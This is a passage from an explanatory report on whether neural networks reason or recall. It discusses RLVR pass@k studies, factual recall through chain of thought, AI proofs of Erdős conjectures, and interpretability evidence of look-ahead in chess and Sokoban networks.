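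Hintikka responded by distinguishing two kinds of information. Depth information is based only on the cases that are really possible, and valid inference never increases it. Surface information is also based on cases that nobody has yet shown to be impossible, so it increases each time a reasoner rules one out. The description of a case can contain a hidden contradiction, and exposing it may require introducing new objects into the argument, as when a geometry proof needs an extra line. In first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", a systematic search will eventually expose any hidden contradiction, but no procedure can decide for every description whether it contains one. A reasoner therefore has no general way to calculate depth information in advance.

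Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi pointed out in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009) that this leaves out the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not". Hintikka's measure assigns no new information to inferences in that logic, although some of them are extremely hard to find. Similarly, a machine can go through every case in the 24 puzzle, but the player doesn't have the answer until someone or something has done so.

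The strongest form of the recall view assumes that whatever follows from stored knowledge is itself stored, which is also the assumption behind the scandal of deduction. If that were so, anyone who has read the rules of Nim would already remember the winning move for heaps of 20, 33 and 46, but that isn't what people mean by remembering.

In *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning* (2011), the machine learning researcher Léon Bottou suggested that reasoning could mean "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". If he is right, reasoning always uses knowledge the reasoner already has, so finding learned pieces in a search is no evidence that the search is recall.

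Bottou's definition is very broad. One of his examples is a face recognizer. Labelled photographs of each person are scarce, but it is easier to train a network to judge whether two pictures show the same person, and an engineer can then reuse part of that network in the recognizer. In this example, the engineer chooses how to combine the parts. The definition also doesn't require anyone to try alternatives, so a Nim player who applies the memorized binary sum to new heaps is reasoning too. The definition therefore answers the recall view without giving search a special role.

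### How checking changes the odds

The longer a solution is, the harder it becomes to find the right combination by luck. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and at each one a model proposes the right step with probability 0.1. If the model writes whole solutions blindly, each has a probability of $0.1^{10}$ of being right, so it succeeds about once in ten billion tries. If something checks each step, and the model keeps trying until a step passes, each step takes ten tries on average and the solution takes about 100. For $n$ steps with probability $p$ each:

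$$\text{blind: } \frac{1}{p^{n}} = 10^{10} \text{ solutions} \qquad \text{checked: } \frac{n}{p} = 100 \text{ steps}$$

The model has the same stored steps and probabilities in both cases. So its stored knowledge can't explain why it can't find the solution in one case and finds it easily in the other.

This kind of check has to identify steps that lead to the solution, not just legal ones. In the 24 puzzle, 3 × 8 = 24 is correct arithmetic but doesn't help solve the puzzle. An infallible guide to which steps lead to the solution would cut the work to at most 38 tries (14 for the first step, 18 for the second and 6 for the last), but the only way to build one is to search the rest of the puzzle. Proof checkers have the same limitation, since they accept any valid line, whether or not it helps complete the proof. In practice, the guide is often a trained value network, and a defender of the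 recall view can fairly point out that its estimates of which steps are promising came from training.

A trained guide also makes mistakes. The table below shows what happens if it accepts every right step but also some wrong ones. The last column assumes that a reliable test can identify a finished solution and that the search restarts from the beginning after each failure.

| Share of wrong steps that pass | Chance that all ten accepted steps are right | Average number of steps proposed per correct solution |
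|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100 |
| 1% | 42% | about 220 |
| 5% | 2.4% | about 2,800 |
| 10% | 0.16% | about 32,000 |
| 50% | 0.000004% | about 460 million |
| 100% (no check) | 0.00000001% | 100 billion |

Nine out of ten proposed steps are wrong, so if a check lets through one in twenty of these, almost a third of the steps that pass are wrong, and a chain of ten is rarely correct throughout. Even this poor check reduces the work from 100 billion steps to 2,800.

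Rejecting right steps usually does less harm. A check that rejects half of them at random only doubles the average, to 200. But if the check always rejects a step that the solution needs, the search will never succeed. For example, a player who throws away every fraction will never solve the 24 puzzle. The search also fails if the model gives a needed step a probability of zero. The recall view is right that selecting among proposals can't produce a step that the system never proposes.

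It is less clear when a step counts as missing. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note that a language model normally gives every possible token some probability above zero, so no solution is strictly absent. Many solutions are so unlikely that nobody will ever see them, but training can change that. If it raises the probability of each step in a ten-step solution from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance of a correct blind attempt rises from one in ten billion to one in 1,024. A model can therefore start solving a problem it had almost no chance of solving before, without learning any step it couldn't already produce.

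### What reinforcement learning adds

Yue and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes solutions, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. They compared the trained models' pass@k scores with those of the "base" models the training started from.

The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of mathematics problems. Further tests covered programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the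 training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

A model that gets hundreds of attempts might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics problems. These were the ones a model got right at least once but less than 5% of the time. The base model had 25 of these and wrote at least one sound chain of thought for 24. The trained model also had 25, with sound reasoning for 23. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the base models' lead.

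They also found that the base model was very likely to write the trained model's solutions itself. But they tested only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model, which is weak evidence that all of the trained models' reasoning was already in the base model.

Distillation, in which a smaller model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored well above its base model however many attempts both were given. So a model can acquire new ways to solve problems when its training examples come from outside.

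Work from 2026 found much the same pattern. In a small experiment with Qwen3-14B, *What Broke & Why* reports a gain of 2.1 percentage points with one attempt but a fall from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for where trained models lose their alternative solutions and found that most of the change comes before the first arithmetic operation. When they supplied the opening of an approach that the trained model had almost stopped using, the model completed the solution 21.2% of the time, up from 1.8%. The model could still carry out these solutions but rarely started them on its own.

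All of this is better evidence about training than about search. The base model's score with 128 attempts already comes from a simple search, in which the model proposes solutions and a program picks out the ones that work. If a correct solution turns up once in 200 attempts, it would be strange to say the model remembered it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) groups search with distillation as a way to add solutions, and contrasts both with reinforcement learning on a model's own samples, which mostly changes how often existing solutions appear.

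### Replies to the pass@k results

One reply is that the training was too short. In the ProRL project, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for much longer, using measures to keep its answers varied. According to Wu and colleagues, the ProRL team argued that base models keep up with reinforcement-trained ones only in subjects they were already trained on heavily, and that reinforcement learning can add much more in other subjects.

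Wu and colleagues tested two versions of the ProRL model against its base model, question by question. Depending on the subject, each model had between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts. The second version gave these results:

| Who solved the question | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the ProRL model | 48 |
| Only the base model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

On some tasks, ProRL had a large lead with one attempt but lost it with many. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first version was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% and the base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. ProRL kept its lead on three other kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts tested. Of the 48 questions that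 only the second version solved, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the ProRL team's argument, but so were 113 of the 175 losses.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object to using pass@256 as the measure. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the best estimate of its success rate is 1/8, and

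$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1$$

By this measure the problem is already solved, so more training on it can't raise the score. It can still make the model's answers less varied, which lowers the score on other problems. Most training goes into problems like these, so pass@256 could fall even if the model was also learning to solve new ones.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, accuracy on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they instead trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's score on difficult tests. Even under ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times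 became solvable, although a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable within 256 attempts.

But failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model had no chance of solving a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Labiad and colleagues chose test problems that their large model had failed in all of 128 attempts. With another 128 attempts and no hints, the same model solved 19% of them. Some of the problems that Wu and Chen and their colleagues counted as gains or losses would probably switch from one to the other if someone repeated the tests.

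The evidence favours Yue and colleagues' view that this training usually makes solutions the base model finds occasionally come up much more often. It doesn't support a strict limit, because longer or better-aimed training also seems to add some new solutions. Most of these tests used fairly small open models (1 to 32 billion parameters), so the results may not hold for the leading systems of late 2026.

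### Thinking that helps a model remember

The best evidence for the recall view comes from questions that require no working out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked three language models two sets of 1,000 factual questions with written reasoning switched on or off. Nearly all the questions needed only one fact. Gekhman and Herzig's (2026) shorter account of the work, *Thinking to recall*, gives the example of a question asking when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. A model can't deduce the year, so it must recall it.

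Reasoning still helped all three models give more correct answers, and the advantage often grew with the number of attempts, up to 100. For one model on one set of questions, pass@k nearly doubled. Reasoning did not help noticeably more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, although there were too few complex questions to be sure.

To find the cause, Gekhman and colleagues first replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated until the text was as long as the original. Accuracy with one attempt still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the extra forward passes themselves helped somewhat. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results worse on the first set, and no amount matched real reasoning across many attempts.

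To test the content of the reasoning, they then extracted a short list of the facts the model had mentioned in each piece, and removed statements that gave away the answer. They switched reasoning off and gave the model the list along with the question. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k, and did much better than meaningless text of a similar length.

One question was to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model incorrectly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly when given the list without the tenth king's entry. When given filler instead of the list, it named the seventh king.

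Recalling false facts had the opposite effect. On the first set of questions, the model answered correctly 41.4% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions might lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

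*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated facts that a model had stored from facts that it had not. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts examined, but only 5–15% of the unstored ones. If thinking worked mainly by deriving answers from other knowledge, we would expect it to help more with the unstored facts.

So a model can write at length, use much more computation and still only be remembering something. This is a problem for anyone who treats visible thinking as proof of reasoning, whether or not chains of thought contain searches. Thinking may not always work this way, since these researchers chose questions that leave nothing to derive. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, describe reasoning to reach a memory as "qualitatively different" from the kind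 that reinforcement learning usually trains. They suggest that the right text for recall is whatever brings the memory out, which need not be a deduction.

### Problems whose answers nobody had

A fairer test of the recall view would use problems that no one had solved when the model was trained. The research organization Epoch AI published such a test in September 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check line by line.

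Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It could run code and had a library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but no internet access. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, at costs of $218 and $247. It disproved a third in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded this result because it cost $405 at the model's actual prices. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

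Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports separately from the benchmark score. Across all its attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced nothing.

One of the five is the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962. A graph here is a set of $n$ points, some of which are joined by lines, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture is that any graph with more than $(k-2)n/2$ lines contains every possible tree on $k$ points, if $n$ is at least $k$.

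Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. Put the $n$ points in some order and pick a later point that has a line to the first one. If the graph has $m$ lines, there are exactly $2m(n-1)!$ ways to do this, since each line can supply the first point from either end and the other $n-1$ points can then go in any order. An argument by induction shows that, if some tree on $k$ points is missing from the graph, the number of ways is at most $(k-2)\,n!$. Therefore

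$$2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n! \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \le \frac{(k-2)\,n}{2}$$

and a graph with more lines than this can't be missing any such tree. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Counting in two ways and induction are both textbook methods, so this resembles the 24 puzzle on a much larger scale: the techniques were familiar, and the combination had escaped people for more than sixty years.

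Astra could not have memorized this proof, because none was known. It also proved another conjecture, about the prime factors of sums, four times, in what Adamczewski and Bloom think are three distinct ways. We would expect the same proof each time if Astra were reproducing a memorized one, although two disproofs of a different conjecture were essentially the same.

A defender of the recall view can still argue, perhaps correctly, that these proofs only rearrange what Astra had learned. Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged old work. But if finding a proof that mathematicians had wanted since 1962 counts as recall, so does most human mathematics, and calling something recall no longer distinguishes it from reasoning.

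The results are weaker evidence about how much the search contributed. Astra worked for many hours on each problem with a proof checker and other tools, and the benchmark run did not test it without these tools. It succeeded in only one of three attempts at the Erdős–Sós conjecture, so the outcome depended on more than its weights.

By October 29, 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from an OpenAI release that month, which contained 722 papers on 372 open problems according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). These solutions were not produced under Epoch AI's fixed budget, so they can't be added to Astra's score. Mathematicians are still working out how much in them is new. Bloom thinks the hardest of Astra's own five is a proof about how many lines a graph can have before it must contain a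 given pattern. He expects it to take some time to establish how that proof relates to earlier work by people.

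## The view that an instant answer can itself be reasoned

A third view holds that whether an answer is reasoned depends on the computation inside the network, even if nothing outside the network proposes or checks candidates. It rejects the claim that an answer given without any search must have come from memory, which people who equate reasoning with search and people who call search a slow kind of recall tend to accept. The Nim player who applies the binary sum gives a quick answer that nobody had stored. A network might go further and work through future moves during a single forward pass. Its answer would look instant from outside but would depend on look-ahead, which means using information about future states to choose the present step.

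Researchers can't tell from a network's moves alone whether this happens, so they have to look for evidence inside trained networks. They can read the numbers each layer produces, called activations, then change some of them and see whether the answer changes.

### Whether one pass has room for a search

Before there was much evidence on this question, Beren Millidge (2022) argued in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* that "direct optimizers", which do roughly what this report calls explicit search, typically need many iterations. A standard network runs a pass of fixed length, with no loops and no support for branching, so he expected that a powerful optimizer would have trouble forming inside such a network.

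One commenter on Millidge's post thought this was too confident. The commenter argued that the idea that optimization needs repeated steps comes from graph search, and that nobody really knows what optimization requires of a network's design. Language models are also good at imitating people who pursue goals, the commenter added, which suggests that something close to search happens within a pass. Another commenter replied that training on such a scale could produce rules of thumb that look goal-directed but involve no search. A third mostly sided with Millidge and thought that, setting aside extremely deep networks, real deliberation plausibly needs some repetition.

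A maze example shows that the first commenter was right in principle. Suppose a network takes in a map of a maze. Its first layer marks every open square next to the exit, its second layer marks every open square next to those, and so on, and each mark records the direction back towards the exit. After 15 layers, every square within 15 steps of the exit holds the first move of a shortest route. The network has in effect tried all the routes at once. It needs no loop, because a loop that always runs 15 times can be written out as 15 layers. However, the network has no answer for a player 16 steps from the exit.

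So one pass can contain a short search. However, the maze network is imaginary and has hand-designed layers, so experiments are needed to find out whether training produces anything similar.

### Future moves inside a chess network

The best-known evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built like AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the program's policy network without its search. The network picks a move in one forward pass and still plays strongly. It is a 15-layer transformer with a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads move information between squares.

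In one of Jenner and colleagues' chess puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it. Black's only reply is to take the knight, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece goes there until the third move.

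The researchers chose positions where look-ahead was likely. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a best line at least three moves long. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, and then the ones that Leela's network got wrong. That left 22,500, or 2.5%. Many of these begin with a sacrifice that the opponent takes, so in 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker when the reply landed on a different square. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and their results can't show how often it does.

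Their main test is activation patching. They make a "corrupted" copy of the position with one small change, such as an extra piece, that alters which move the network prefers. They run the network on the copy and save its activations, then run it on the original position with the saved activations swapped in for one square at one layer. If the probability of the winning move drops sharply, the choice depended on information held at that square. They picked changes that affected Leela's network a lot and the weaker one only a little, so that the test would pick up what the stronger network does differently.

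They measure the drop in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the winning move. If a move starts at 50% and its log odds fall by $d$, its new probability is

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{d}}$$

Patching showed that the third move's square was unusually important in the middle layers. Jenner and colleagues then investigated how the information gets from there to the first move. For each of the 4,096 (64 × 64) ordered pairs of squares, every attention head has a number that sets how much information passes from one square to the other. In one head, L12H12 (the twelfth in layer 12), the number linking the third move's square to the first move's square was often large, and in 29.8% of puzzles it was the largest of all 4,096. They describe this head as moving information "backward in time", and they tested it by setting only that number to zero.

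They also found 78 heads whose connections resemble the legal moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In the example, a rook head would link h4 to the squares that a rook on h4 attacks. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they blocked information from leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece that moves there. The network could still represent the third move but could no longer use these heads to work out its consequences.

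| Intervention | Fall in log odds of the winning move | Effect on a move that started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the third move's square at layer 10 | 1.88 on average | falls to 13% |
| Patch whichever of 61 other squares matters most | 0.55 on average | falls to 37% |
| Set one number in L12H12 to zero | over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles | falls below 18% |
| Block the heads for the piece that moves third | at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | falls to 18% or lower |

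The single number in L12H12 has a large effect in only a minority of puzzles, so this head can't be the whole mechanism. The result for the piece heads is broader and perhaps more telling, because whether the network plays the knight move depends on what a rook would do from h4 two moves later.

The last test used a probe, a simple model trained to read information out of a network's activations. For each square $y$, the probe computes

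$$\text{score}(y) = (U h_y)\cdot(V h_{t_1})$$

where $h_y$ is the list of activations on that square, $h_{t_1}$ is the list on the first move's target square, and $U$ and $V$ are tables of numbers learned in training. It predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score. After layer 12, it found the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights reached only 15%, so the probe was not working out the moves for itself. The 92% applies to puzzles that have one best line and that the network solves, which makes high accuracy possible in the first place.

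### Longer lines and second choices

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied the same network and tried to trace its look-ahead over more moves and to test whether it considers several lines.

To test how far ahead the network looks, Cruz used puzzles with best lines of five and seven moves. The seventh move is the player's fourth, since the two sides alternate. Probes were less accurate for moves further ahead, and for the seventh move they did poorly, though still better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of what the network represents.

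L12H12 also carried information from some of these later moves. The head responded to certain arrangements of squares, such as when the opponent captures the piece the player just moved and the player then moves to a different square. It seemed to respond to this arrangement whether it came at moves one to three or three to five, which suggests one general mechanism instead of a separate rule for each distance. But when all three moves of a short puzzle landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

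The opponent's replies are harder to explain. A search program has to take them into account, because how good a move is depends on how the opponent can reply. Yet patching the square of a reply had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves also landed there. Probes could find the replies in the activations, so the network represents them, but it is unclear how it uses them. Jenner and colleagues had seen the same thing and suggested that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that removing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse.

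To test whether the network compares lines, Cruz used 609 puzzles with exactly two good lines, about equally strong, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other, so at least two lines can influence the choice during the same pass. The effects were smaller than in the puzzles with one line. Because Cruz selected only positions with two good options, the result is also far from showing that the network compares dozens of candidates, as AlphaZero's search does.

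Cruz also concedes that these tests can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network could have learned a pattern for "give up the knight, then mate with the rook on h4", and the activations on h4 would then matter just as much. The piece heads and the repeated use of L12H12 count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which every puzzle matches its own stored entry, because the network applies these parts to many positions, including new ones. In this respect the network is more like a player who has learned the binary sum for Nim than one who has a table of winning moves. But the network may look ahead by matching patterns, in which case planning and pattern matching are compatible descriptions.

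### Plans that take shape over several passes

Networks trained to play Sokoban show more clearly how a plan can form. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries its activations over from one step to the next, to play the game. It learned by trial and error, without a search program or a model of the game.

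*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that Guez and colleagues thought the network was planning partly because it solved more levels when it had time to process the opening position before moving. Six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network of the same design and used probes to look for the plan. One probe predicted the direction in which a box would leave each square, with over 90% accuracy up to 50 steps in advance.

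Editing the activations to change a box's predicted direction changed the network's action to match in 49% of cases. Some of the failures were edits that would have trapped a box against a wall. Trying all three alternative directions, and counting a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, raised the figure to 82.5%.

The plan also became longer and more accurate during the extra steps. Without them, the network tended to push the first box too early in levels where that push could block the rest. The network had apparently learned to delay moves it could not undo. It sometimes walked in a circle before it pushed anything, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

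Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching, which requires comparing several plans by their predicted outcomes. They found no sign that the network assigned values to competing plans, and the levels where extra time helped were not the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine the most positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

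Later work by an overlapping team complicates that conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the weights build the plan. They found groups of activations, which they call path channels, that each represent a direction. A high value at a square means that a box there will move that way. The weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, much like the layers in the maze example. At an obstacle, the weights produce negative values and carry them back along the path, which erases its last few steps and lets another route emerge. Where two paths conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. Bush and colleagues had also described the process as a search from both ends, based on their own probes.

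Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids. Remembered solutions would not explain this result, because the network had seen no 40 × 40 levels in training.

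The network extends paths, abandons dead ends and lets rival routes compete, which comes close to a search. But nobody has shown that the winning path wins because the network predicts a better outcome for it, so the process may not meet the 2024 definition. It also takes more than a single pass, since the network runs its three layers three times for every action and keeps its activations between actions. These results therefore fit Millidge's expectation that optimization needs iteration. Taufeeque and colleagues did find a plan that influenced behaviour in a network without loops, but most of their other findings did not carry over to it.

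Language models can also choose a word in advance and write the words before it to fit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activations for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". But the model was looking ahead only a few words, and it could easily have recalled which words rhyme with "grab it". It also wrote the line over many forward passes.

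### When the network finds the right move and plays another

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela's network solves, but the most demanding test of their account comes from puzzles it fails. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if the layers after a given point contributed nothing. In many puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

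Using the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They kept only forgotten puzzles in which the network, after the correct first move, gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves, so it could finish the winning line but did not start it. About 46% of the lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

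Sandmann and colleagues have good evidence that the right move doesn't appear in one of the 15 layers just by luck. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention heads, and only the final feed-forward layer, which processes each square separately, displaced it. They also repeated the earlier tests and found the look-ahead intact. The third move's square was again unusually important, and probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer, setting the one number in L12H12 to zero removed the correct move from first place 29.9% of the time.

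The moves that replaced the correct ones were mostly cautious. In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. To see where the caution came from, Sandmann and colleagues used measures of king safety and threats from an older version of Stockfish. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

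where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the layer gives to move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move changes a measure such as the safety of the player's own king. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and later layers shifted towards safe ones.

They then pushed the activations at layer 13 in the opposite direction, so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a separate set of 10,000 ordinary ones, but failed 129 that it had solved before. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

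This is good evidence that a learned preference for safety causes many of the failures. But the 71.7% may overstate how many answers the change recovered, because with it the model also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles in which no layer had ranked the correct move first, where there was no forgotten answer to recover. Sacrifices and attacks are often correct in puzzles, so a general push towards aggression would help even if it had nothing to do with look-ahead.

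Leela's policy network learns to match how often a tree search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The training objective would therefore have favored the correct move if these positions had come up. They probably never did, and the network instead followed a preference that works well in ordinary games.

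Patching and probes can therefore show that a network represents future moves and that its output depends on them. But both were true in the forgotten puzzles, and the network still played something else. A defender of the view can reply that the network did reason but didn't act on the result, like a player who calculates a winning sacrifice and then is too nervous to play it. That seems fair, but it means an answer doesn't count as reasoned just because some reasoning took place in the pass that produced it.

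The forgotten puzzles also suggest that the network does little comparing of moves. The network that chooses the moves is also a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move it chose. Running it once on each of those two positions and playing the move with the better result would have corrected nearly all of these mistakes. A search routinely makes such comparisons, and with enough search, the full Leela program solves the forgotten puzzles.

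## The view that the two differ only in when the computing is done

Leela's policy network learned to imitate the results of earlier searches, while the full program runs a new search before each move. According to a fourth view, the only difference that matters is when the computing is done. Both the network and the search compute their answers, so neither should count as reasoning more than the other.

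### Preparation and deliberation

Newell described the trade-off behind this view in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). A system can prepare for a task by storing knowledge and retrieving it when the right situation comes up, or it can deliberate by generating possible situations and examining them once it has the task. Newell drew a chart with stored knowledge on one axis and search on the other, and added curves joining combinations that perform equally well. A designer can therefore add knowledge and cut search without changing performance. Human chess masters store much more knowledge and search much less than Hitech, a chess machine from the 1980s. Which combination on a curve is most efficient depends on how scarce memory and processing time are.

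The chart shows only performance, so it leaves open whether every system on a curve reasons. The timing view adds the claim that they all do. On this view, if two systems play equally well, and engineers can swap the stored knowledge of one for the search of the other, then "recall" and "reasoning" are just names for two ways of computing the same move.

Millidge separates the two methods, which he calls direct and amortized optimization, more sharply. He argues that they would give different results even with unlimited computing. A direct optimizer would find the best answer. An amortized one would perfectly reproduce the distribution of answers in its training data, which may not include the best answer. So a chess search can play arbitrarily well with only the rules and enough computing, but a network has to be trained on millions of games.

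This would be a difference of kind only if the dataset stayed the same. A commenter on Millidge's post objected that people who train game-playing systems would mostly use extra computing to gather more experience, which would improve both the dataset and the best result that amortization could reach. Millidge also draws his line between methods, not between whole systems. He thinks advanced AI will probably combine the two methods and rely mainly on amortization, and that people switch between them depending on how familiar and demanding a task is.

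Another commenter gave an example that fits the timing view. Suppose a trained model scores a language model's answers. One developer uses the scores to train the language model, so that its first answer is usually good. Another leaves the language model alone, samples many answers to each question and returns the one with the highest score. Both developers optimize for the same scores, but the first does so before the question arrives and the second does so after.

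### When training pays for itself

If both methods give equally good answers, the choice between them comes down to cost. Let $C$ be the one-off cost of training, $s$ the cost of a search and $p$ the cost of a forward pass. Answering $n$ questions costs $ns$ with search and $C + np$ with the network, so training pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{C}{s-p}$$

questions. If training costs 1,000,000 units, a search costs 101 and a forward pass costs 1, the break-even point is 10,000 questions. If a search costs only 3 units, it is 500,000.

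An experiment with the board game Hex gives more realistic numbers. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, ran a tree search, with no network to guide it, on 400,000 positions, using 10,000 simulations for each. They then trained a network to imitate the search's choices. Playing without any search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the original tree search, so the two were about equally strong.

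The main training cost was the 400,000 searches, because searching took far longer than adjusting the network. A forward pass cost roughly as much as one simulation, since consulting the network during a search about halved the search's speed. If we ignore the smaller costs and take $p$ as $s/10{,}000$, the break-even point is

$$\frac{400{,}000\,s}{s - s/10{,}000} \approx 400{,}040 \text{ moves.}$$

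A game on the 9 × 9 board has at most 81 moves, or about 40 per player, so the network must play at least 10,000 games before it saves as much computation as its training used. For a single tournament, search would take much less computation.

The rule needs a correction when the network's answers are worse. Let $g$ be the amortization gap, the average loss in quality per question, and let $v$ be the cost of losing one unit of quality. The break-even point becomes

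$$n = \frac{C}{s - p - vg}$$

If $vg$ is as large as $s - p$, training never pays for itself, however many questions come in.

### How search becomes a trained response

Anthony and colleagues also had the search and the network improve each other, in a method called expert iteration. It repeats four steps:

1. The network plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from them.
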